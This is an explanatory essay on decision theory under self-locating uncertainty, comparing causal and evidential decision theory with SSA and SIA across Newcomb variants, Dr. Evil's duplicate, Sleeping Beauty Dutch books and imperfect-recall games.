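An agent's ex ante optimal policy is the one that does best as judged before anyone is copied or has to choose. In the standard Newcomb problem, that policy is to take one box, but CDT recommends taking both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigated whether a causal decision theorist could always endorse the ex ante optimal policy if she had suitable beliefs about who she might be. They judge a policy as EDT would, by the outcome an agent should expect if she follows it.

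In one of their examples, the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Judged in advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. They model the predictor as tossing a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with a 50% chance of putting in the million. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is therefore right half the time after heads and always after tails, which gives the 75% accuracy.

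The case now resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, because one agent faces the choice after heads and two do after tails. An agent who reasons by SSA, counting only the agents in the game, assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, while one who reasons by SIA assigns 1/3. Both take one box if the transparent box holds $1,000, but they disagree if it holds $400,000.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one box, $1,000 in the transparent box | Advantage of one box, $400,000 in the transparent box |
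|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| CDT with SIA | 1/3 | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| Judged in advance | | $499,000 | $100,000 |

With $400,000 at stake, CDT with SSA recommends taking both boxes, although taking one is the better policy. CDT with SIA recommends the better policy in both cases. Its figures are exactly two-thirds of those in the bottom row because an average of 1.5 agents face the choice. SIA assigns credence to each situation in proportion to how often it arises, so a causal decision theorist who uses it weighs the effects of her choice in the same proportions as someone planning in advance.

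Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when an agent's choices depend on one another only through exact copies, CDT with SIA always permits the ex ante optimal policy. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins whose behaviour depends on the agent's in other ways. They use a version of CDT on which a policy is acceptable if it is what philosophers call "ratifiable", meaning that an agent who expects to follow it never expects to cause a better outcome by departing from it.

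In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora has taken a drug that prevents new memories, and the police will wake her twice to ask for her decision. She counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Silence always costs Dorothea 2 units of utility, while Theodora's silence is worth 3 to her. Dorothea thinks that if she herself stays silent with probability p, Theodora will do so on each awakening with probability

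1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same probabilities would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening and copied the majority's choice five times out of six. So Dorothea can reason as if six simulations of her existed in Theodora's mind, which gives her a credence of 1/7 in being herself and 6/7 in being one of the simulations. With these beliefs, CDT permits her to stay silent with probability 0.88, which is the ex ante optimal policy.

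Nobody in the story runs a simulation, and it is odd for Dorothea to be 86% confident that she is in her sister's mind. As a possible justification, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether you might be a thing should depend only on how it behaves or functions. If something is sure to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself. But a perfect prediction could then count as a copy even if it had no experiences, which goes beyond the indifference principle. These credences look more like a way to make CDT give the right advice than an answer to the question of who Dorothea is.

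CDT also permits two other policies in this example. One is to always testify, which is worth about 2.08 to Dorothea, compared with 2.19 for the best policy. The other is to stay silent with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available. CDT permits all three because, given what she expects to do, no small change in how often she stays silent would causally benefit her. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT permits the best policy, but a causal decision theorist still needs a further reason to choose it.

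Literal simulation models work only if the other party's behaviour can be reproduced from a fixed number of samples of the agent's choices. If that behaviour only varies continuously with her policy, models with enough samples can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable with respect to her policy, a rule that Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Generalised Thirding applies directly, without simulations. Under this rule, the agent assigns more credence to being a party whose behaviour is more sensitive to small changes in her policy. Here, too, CDT always permits the ex ante optimal policy.

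### Where modified beliefs are not enough

Cooper and colleagues also show that the approach cannot work in every case. In their example, a demon gives an agent a bottle of wine, which he poisoned the day before if he predicted any chance, however small, that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

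An agent who expects to follow that policy will want to break it. If she is the person holding the bottle, drinking would gain her 1, because the demon predicted that she would abstain and so the wine is safe. If she is instead part of the demon's prediction, her choice makes no difference to her, because the person with the bottle will not drink. Drinking is therefore better overall, so CDT rejects the best policy. The proof assumes only that she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, believes that her choice influences what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that her policy rules out.

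The demon has to distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a trillion, which it couldn't do by running simulations and watching what they chose. This makes the example far-fetched for humans, but less so for a program, since a predictor might be able to read the probabilities directly from the program's code.

The other limitation, which is closer to the copying cases, is that all the positive results assume that the agent and those who depend on her can randomize separately. Suppose she can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither and pay nothing. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a box chosen at random.

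If the agent and the simulation can each toss their own coin, she should pay $1 for a box chosen at random. She then finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But if they always make the same choice, the box she takes is always empty, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT doesn't permit this, because whatever she thinks the simulation did, one box has at least an even chance of holding $3, and if she might be the original, she wants to pay $1 for it. An exact copy of a deterministic program cannot toss its own coin, so when copies match most closely, changing what an agent believes about herself won't always reconcile CDT with the best policy.

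In all these results, the agent and her simulations have the same utility function. When Dorothea supposes that she is in Theodora's mind, she still wants a short sentence for Dorothea. So the results don't apply to a simulation who cares only about herself.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes changing the theory instead of the agent's beliefs. Barnett thinks standard CDT wrongly ignores predictions and simulations of the agent. In Barnett's "policy-based" version, the agent chooses a policy, which can affect the prediction as well as her own act. The drawback is that she must sometimes disregard what she has observed.

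### Why Dr. Evil should surrender

CDT can advise Dr. Evil to surrender when the Philosophy Defense Force threatens to torture his duplicate, even though he cares only about himself. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him, torture is worth −100, and surrendering is worth 0 whether he is the original or the duplicate. Let q be his credence that he is the original.

EU(surrender) = 0

EU(refuse) = 10q − 100(1 − q)

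When q is one half, refusing is worth −45, so CDT advises him to surrender. If he is the duplicate, surrendering will cause the Force to treat him well, which is a much greater benefit than the 10 he loses if he is the original.

EDT gives the same figures. The duplicate exists whether or not Dr. Evil surrenders, so his choice gives him no evidence about whether he is the original or the duplicate.

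Elga argues mainly about what Dr. Evil should believe, which he separates from how Dr. Evil's beliefs and values should guide him. Dr. Evil's memories of being Dr. Evil are not evidence that he is the original, because the duplicate has the same memories. They therefore can't justify a resolution he might make before the message arrives, to stay certain that he is the original and dismiss the duplicate as one more deluded inmate of the Force's laboratory. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first awakening. When O'Leary wakes at one, he doesn't remember an earlier awakening, but this gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock, since he will have no such memory at two either.

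The conclusion depends on indifference, but not on exactly equal credences. With these payoffs, Dr. Evil should refuse only if he is more than 10/11 (about 91%) confident that he is the original. Weatherson rejects the indifference principle, but an opponent who merely doubted the figure of one half would still have to advise surrender, unless those doubts left Dr. Evil either that confident or with no usable credence at all. Both theories imply that he should refuse in the first case, and neither implies what he should do in the second.

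Dr. Evil's case also shows that a change of mind after copying is not unique to EDT. Suppose that before anyone duplicates him, he could bind himself never to surrender, and that he cares only about the man with his present body. Both theories imply that he should bind himself, since that man would then get 10 instead of 0. Both also imply that he should undo the commitment, if he can, once he reads the message. Someone could therefore charge a causal decision theorist to make the commitment and then charge him again to undo it, which was not possible in the button game. He changes his mind because his values are self-regarding and he no longer knows whether he is the original or the duplicate.

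### Responding to copies and creating them

Dr. Evil responds to a duplicate that exists whatever he does. The agent at the "sim" button decides whether there will be any copies. A more general form of the earlier rule for creating copies shows where the theories part. It applies when each agent's payoff depends only on her own act and on whether she is the original or a copy. Let p₁ and p₀ be her probabilities of being a copy if she does A and if she does B. Under EDT,

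V(A) − V(B) = (1 − p₁) × (gain to an original from doing A instead of B) + p₁ × (gain to a copy from doing A instead of B) + (p₁ − p₀) × (how much better off a copy is than an original if both do B)

CDT also has the first two terms, but with the agent's actual credence that she is a copy in place of p₁. These terms let CDT take copies into account, since an act that does little for an original may do a great deal for a copy. Only EDT has the third term, which is zero unless the act is evidence about whether she is a copy.

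| Act | Gain to an original | Gain to a copy | Rise in the probability of being a copy | Advantage of being a copy | Net value under EDT | Net value under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil surrenders | −10 | 100 | 0 | −110 | 45 | 45 |
| Pressing "sim" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Paying 1 to create 99 fortunate copies | −1 | −1 | 0.99 | 10 | 8.9 | −1 |

Only the third term could make the last of these acts worthwhile, so a self-regarding causal decision theorist refuses.

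A causal decision theorist may still create copies because of what they cause. Suppose she cares about the original's money and is about to face a predictor who is 95% accurate and bases predictions on questionnaires. She knows that she will take both boxes, so she expects $51,000. She can then pay the predictor to simulate her instead. If she accepts, she will later be unsure whether she is the simulation, so she will take one box. The simulation will do the same, so the original will find the million. She should pay up to $949,000 for this, even though she knows when she pays that she is the original.

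Suppose instead that she has no such chance, takes both boxes, and is holding the opaque one unopened. For a fee, she can run 99 simulations of this moment in which the box turns out to be full. The simulated agents will make the same choice about the fee as she does, and she values simulated money as much as real money. If she cares only about herself, the simulations are worth about $940,000 to her under EDT, because they would raise her probability of finding a million from 5% to 99%. Under CDT they are worth nothing to her, since they cannot change what is in the box she is holding.

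## Betting with copies: which pairs of decision theory and self-locating belief are consistent

An agent who might be a copy needs a decision theory and a rule for self-locating credence, and some combinations lose her money. The Sleeping Beauty problem is a good test of these combinations because a coin toss, which Beauty can't influence, determines how often she wakes. Her two awakenings after tails are like an original and a copy facing the same choice.

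### Four prices for one ticket

Each time Beauty wakes, she can pay c for a ticket that is worth 1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. She wants to maximize her total winnings, and she knows she will make the same choice at every awakening.

On Sunday she can work out the best plan without any self-locating credences. If she plans to buy, she will lose c after heads and gain 1 − c twice after tails, so the plan is worth

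½ × (−c) + ½ × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 3c/2

The ex ante optimal policy is therefore to buy whenever the price is below 2/3.

Once she wakes, her choice depends on her decision theory and her theory of self-locating belief. If she follows CDT, she counts only the ticket in front of her, because her choice now can't affect what she does on the other day. If she follows EDT, she counts two tickets after tails, because buying now is evidence that she buys on the other day too.

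| Pair | Value of buying | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 × (1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 × 2(1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 × 2(1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 4/5 |
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 × (1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 1/2 |

The first two pairs agree with the Sunday plan. Armstrong observes that they generally lead to the same decisions, so nobody could tell from Beauty's bets which of them she holds. Of the other two pairs, CDT with SSA makes her refuse tickets at 0.60 that would earn her 0.10 per experiment on average, and EDT with SIA makes her buy tickets at 0.75 that lose her 0.125 per experiment on average.

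These prices apply if she cares about her total winnings across awakenings. If she cared only about the winnings of her present awakening, she would count one ticket under either decision theory, and would pay up to 2/3 with SIA and 1/2 with SSA.

### Counting the second awakening twice

EDT with SIA fails because it double-counts the fact that there are two awakenings after tails and one after heads. SIA doubles the odds of tails, and EDT doubles the stakes. Either adjustment alone leads to the right price, but together they give tails four times the weight of heads. If tails led to N awakenings, the most she should pay for a ticket would be N/(N + 1), but with EDT and SIA she would pay up to N²/(N² + 1). With a thousand awakenings, that is 0.999999 instead of about 0.999.

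A similar mistake can happen when the number of copies is certain. Suppose an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and checks it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. It displays "true". N copies of her across a very large universe are checking the same statement on their own calculators. She can make a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, and she cares about the copies' total winnings.

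She first updates to 99% confidence in the statement. She then reasons that her choice is evidence about every copy who saw "true". There are 0.99N of them if the statement is true and only 0.01N if it is false, so she values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

So she accepts, although before looking at the display she would have expected a policy of betting on "true" to lose about $4.50N. The calculator's reliability justifies odds of 99 to 1, but she would bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1 (99 squared).

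With SIA, EDT can recommend creating copies even to an agent who doesn't care about her own fate. Suppose she can give $10 to a charity or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. She can also cheaply make 1,000 copies of herself in her present state of mind, still weighing up this decision. She plans to buy the ticket and make the copies only if it wins. If she supposes that she follows the plan, SIA gives winning a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 and losing a weight of 0.99 × 1. She is then 91% confident of winning, so EDT values the plan at $91, although it brings the charity only $1 on average.

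She had no such reason in the puppy case, because she made her decision before entering a sealed white room. Here the copies make the decision too. SSA avoids this mistake if her reference class contains only the people making the decision. But with a broader class, it leads to the opposite mistake of promising to create people if she *loses*, as the agent watching the boulder did.

### From a bad price to a certain loss

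A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee her a loss. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that the beliefs or decision rules behind the bets are inconsistent.

It is easy to construct a Dutch book against an evidential decision theorist who reasons by SIA. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 0.65 if the coin falls heads and loses 0.60 if it falls tails. She accepts, since the odds are slightly in her favour. At each awakening, he then sells her a ticket for 0.75 that pays 1 if the coin fell tails. After heads she has won 0.65 and lost 0.75, and after tails she has lost 0.60 and won 0.25 twice. Either way, she loses 0.10 overall.

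In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against the answer 1/2, the "halfer" position ("thirders" answer 1/3). On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, she accepts a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Small bonuses make both bets look favourable to a halfer who follows CDT, but she loses about 5 however the coin falls.

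This doesn't work on a halfer who follows EDT. At each awakening, she values the second bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, because she expects to lose it twice after tails, so she refuses it. Briggs, another philosopher, generalized the point in 2010 and proved that two kinds of agent are immune to Dutch books of this sort: thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT. If N is the number of awakenings in a possible world and X is what the bet pays there, both accept when the sum over worlds of

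(prior probability of the world) × N × X

is positive. The thirder gets the factor N from her credences and the halfer gets it from EDT.

However, some halfers can still be led into a certain loss. Suppose the experimenters always tell Beauty when it is Monday. If she reasons by SSA with all her awakenings in the reference class, her confidence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. A bookmaker can sell her a Sunday bet that wins 13 on tails and loses 12 on heads, followed by a Monday bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 15 on tails. She accepts both under either decision theory and loses 2 however the coin lands. Kai Draper and Joel Pust, who devised a Dutch book of this kind, noted that it fails against "double halfers", who remain 50% confident of heads after learning that it is Monday.

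SSA implies double halfing if the reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence. You rule out the worlds in which nobody has that evidence and otherwise keep your prior odds, so you sometimes seem to ignore obvious evidence. In the calculator case, some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true, so a double halfer remains at 50%. But if she follows EDT and cares about the total, she still bets correctly at up to 99 to 1, because she expects 99 times as many copies to share her bet if the statement is true. The people in red jackets would likewise bet sensibly, even though their credence in heads stays at 50%.

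So the two pairs to consider seriously are CDT with SIA and EDT with this narrow version of SSA. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the same two in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, under the names "generalized thirding" and "generalized double halving".

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book that works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders.

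In this version, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. This gives four equally likely sequences: white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey.

Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a first bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin makes Tuesday's room grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers a second bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin came up "opposite". He offers nothing in a grey room.

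| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet, first time | −24 | +9 |
| Second bet, second time | Not offered | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone should accept the first bet, which has an expected gain of 1. Now suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out the sequence of black then grey. Each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white awakening, so halfers and thirders agree that each should get credence 1/3. She is therefore 2/3 confident that the coin came up "opposite".

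If she follows CDT, she values the second bet at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2 and refuses it. If she follows EDT, she reasons that white and black rooms present her with exactly the same kind of choice, so if she accepts here, she would accept in a black room too. She then expects to win the bet twice if the coin came up "opposite", and values accepting at

(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, so she always loses 2.

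Conitzer explains the error as a selection effect. When Beauty is in a white room, she counts what she would win in black rooms in favor of betting. But the bet loses money in a black room only when the sequence is black then grey, which being in a white room rules out. In a black room, she would make the same mistake about white rooms.

Because of the grey room, halfers can't avoid the argument by adopting different credences. In "Technicolor Beauty", the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's earlier variant, Beauty sleeps through Tuesday if the coin lands heads, and she sees a red or a blue piece of paper whenever she wakes. Some versions of halfing keep her credence in heads at 1/2 when she sees the paper, and others reduce it to 1/3. In Conitzer's variant, these versions of halfing agree because she always wakes twice.

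A halfer could still avoid the loss by including white and black awakenings in her reference class and leaving out grey ones. She would then be only 50% confident of "opposite" in a white room, and would value the bet at −3, the same as its value in advance. Conitzer thinks it would be hard to justify excluding grey rooms without mentioning which bets the bookmaker offers in which rooms, and that credences shouldn't depend on which bets are offered.

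### Whether a choice in one room is evidence about another

The most promising reply is to reject the inference from what she does in white rooms to what she does in black ones. If accepting in a white room were evidence only about what she does in white rooms, she would value the bet at −2 and refuse it.

Conitzer argues that this would be unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, you become more confident that she would also be kind to somebody on her right. One could break the connection by adding details, such as a brain scan showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to make decisions in white and black rooms. But one could equally suppose that the scan shows that colour has no effect on her decisions. An adequate decision theory should work in both cases, so the Dutch book needs to succeed in only one of them.

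The premise can also be much weaker than near-certainty. Let d be the amount by which accepting in a white room raises the probability that she accepts in a black one. EDT then values accepting above refusing by

(2/3) × (9 + 9d) − (1/3) × 24 = 6d − 2

She therefore falls for the bet if d is greater than one third. An evidential decision theorist who cooperates with her twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma already relies on a correlation between the choices of two people in separate cells, so she can hardly deny a correlation between her own choices in two rooms.

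She sometimes does better by treating her choice as evidence about more copies. In the calculator case, suppose she treats it as evidence about all N copies, including those who saw "false" and could bet on that instead. She then expects 99% of them to win $1 and 1% to lose $1,000 whether or not the statement is true, so she refuses. But such a broad correlation leads her into the trap in the coloured rooms. Not updating at all works in both cases. In the coloured rooms, if she uses her prior probabilities and evaluates the policy of accepting in both white and black rooms, she gets ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3 and refuses.

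The problem may arise from reasoning as well as observation. Suppose two groups of copies each try to prove a different mathematical statement, and each statement has an independent 50% chance of being true. A copy who proves her group's statement will be 50% confident that both statements are true. If she thinks her bets match those of the other group, she will count the winnings twice if both are true, and will accept odds that she would have rejected before starting the proof. It is much harder to recommend that she never learn from a proof than that she ignore the colour of a room.

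### How much the Dutch book proves

Some Dutch books prove little because the bookmaker knows more than Beauty. In Hitchcock's example, the bookmaker sells a thirder a bet on heads on Sunday, then a bet on tails on Monday only. If she doesn't know it is Monday, he is using information she lacks. If she knows he offers the second bet only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer. Conitzer's bookmaker has no such advantage, since he can go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty, and she can know his whole strategy in advance.

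Conitzer also describes a version without amnesia, in which two Beauties, White and Black, share a bank account and can't communicate. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. If they reason alike and follow EDT, they accept the equivalent bets and their account loses 2 for certain. Conitzer grants that a loss shared by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one, since rational people can do badly together in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But White and Black have the same aim, unlike the prisoners. The argument does not seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something other than another choice, such as a predictor's decision, and Conitzer suggests that evidential decision theorists might retreat to such cases.

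A short web essay, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that Beauty's vulnerability to Dutch books doesn't show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. More recently, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position against Hitchcock's Dutch book by having Beauty follow EDT, and argues that CDT is unsuitable for her problem. This answers Hitchcock well, but an evidential halfer loses in Conitzer's rooms.

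Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to a different assumption, that Beauty should maximize her expected winnings. If she can bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds each time she wakes, betting everything on tails maximizes her expected wealth. But if she does this every time the experiment is repeated, she eventually goes bankrupt. Abramowitz instead has her maximize her long-run growth rate, following the Kelly criterion. She should then bet one third of her wealth on tails at each awakening, whether she calculates this on Sunday or as a thirder on waking. Abramowitz proves that if Beauty accepts only bets that would increase her growth rate, she is immune to Dutch books as a thirder but not as a halfer.

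The halfer in this proof evaluates each awakening's bet separately, as a causal decision theorist does. If she followed EDT and assumed she would make the bet twice after tails, she would use the same test as the thirder and be just as safe. A thirder who followed EDT would still count the second awakening twice and bet three fifths of her wealth instead of one third. So the choice of what to maximize doesn't affect which pairs are consistent here.

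Causal decision theory (CDT) can also lead to a certain loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation, and extends it to a Dutch book. If a certain loss is enough to refute a theory, that objection applies to both causal and evidential decision theory.

### Games with imperfect recall

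Game theorists study these problems as decisions with *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something she knew or did. An *information set* is a group of situations that she can't tell apart. If she can pass through the same information set more than once, as Beauty does after tails, she is *absentminded*.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) treats a forgetful player as a team of agents, one for each information set, who act independently on her behalf. On this approach, EDT and CDT permit the same policies if there is no absentmindedness. Beauty never sees the same colour twice in Conitzer's experiment, so she should refuse the second bet under both theories. But this result depends on the assumption that her choices in white and black rooms are independent, which Conitzer disputes.

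Where there is absentmindedness, EDT can have an advantage. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example that we can picture as a road with three identical junctions. A driver who can't remember how many junctions she has passed gets 10 if she exits at the third, 1 if she drives past all three, and nothing if she exits earlier. If she continues with probability x at each junction, she expects

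10x²(1 − x) + x³

Her expected payoff is highest, at about 1.83, when x is 20/27, or about 74%. If she follows EDT and double halfing, she chooses this policy, because she evaluates the same probability at every junction.

CDT with SIA permits it too, in line with the general result that Cooper and colleagues build on. But it also permits her to exit every time, which is worth 0. If she expects to follow that policy, she must be at the first junction. Continuing just this once would only take her to the second, where she would exit and still get nothing, so CDT gives her no reason to change the policy. Beauty's ticket doesn't have this problem, because the value of one purchase doesn't depend on whether she makes the other.

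CDT does have a computational advantage. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that every game with imperfect recall has at least one outcome that CDT permits, which standard methods can approximate. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Tewolde and colleagues tested several algorithms on 61 problems, some of them about an agent who can't tell whether it is acting in a simulation. A commercial program that searched for the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret-matching algorithms found policies that CDT permits, often many times faster than the usual methods. A programmer therefore has a good reason to settle for such a policy, but being faster to find doesn't make it rational.

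### Choosing without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory doesn't require choosing a pair, because the agent doesn't ask how likely she is to be the original or a copy. She uses the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds, considers the combinations of choices she and the others could make, and picks the one that is best by her own values.

For identical agents, Armstrong derives this from three principles. First, an agent can commit her future self to a decision if her future self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. Second, the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. Third, two problems call for the same decisions if they offer the same possible joint choices, with the same utilities for each agent. If Beauty cares about the total, the first principle alone establishes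 the price of 2/3, because she would commit to it on Sunday.

The third principle is more controversial, since a causal decision theorist can object that it assumes the evidential treatment of other people's choices. Armstrong replies that even a causal decision theorist would want everyone else to follow it, including her own future copies. He needs the principle only for selfish agents.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical by introducing "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the joint choices that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. For example, identical agents who believe that they will choose alike will do so. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because they would reason identically from it and still choose alike. An agent who follows the theory accepts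 self-confirming linkings with anyone who will do the same. In Conitzer's rooms, she would refuse the second bet, because she would compare accepting it in both colours of room, worth −3, with refusing it in both, worth 0.

How much a selfish Beauty should pay for her ticket depends on what she means by "me". In Armstrong's example, heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White, with equal probability, while tails creates both. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about the woman with her own body, and assigns a value of 0 to any world without that woman. At price c, her ticket is worth ¼ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c), so she pays up to 2/3. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty cares about whichever woman exists after heads, and only about herself after tails. Her ticket is worth ½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c), so she pays up to 1/2. The prices differ only because the two Beauties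 have different values, since both have the same information.

In the game where pressing "sim" creates 1,000 copies, the theory and EDT make the same recommendations to agents who share an aim. Both recommend "sim" if the agents care about the original's payoff or the total, and "not sim" if they care about the average. The two theories agree because the game has no chance event. Once an agent supposes that she presses a particular button, she knows how many agents exist, so under EDT she has nothing to count twice.

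The case of a self-regarding agent is harder because the better choice depends on how she is selfish. If she is physically selfish, "sim" is better whether she is the original or a copy, because the original gets 1 instead of 0.9, and a copy gets 0.2 instead of not existing. If she is psychologically selfish, "sim" is better only if she is the original. A copy would compare her own 0.2 with the 0.9 that the only person would have received if everyone had chosen "not sim", and would wish they had.

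The agents' interests then conflict, and Armstrong says the theory is incomplete in such cases without a fair way to divide the gains. The obvious way is to weight all 1,001 agents equally, which yields 0.201 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", as in the evidential calculation. But a weight of 1/1,001 for each agent plays the same role in the calculation as the self-locating credence that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.
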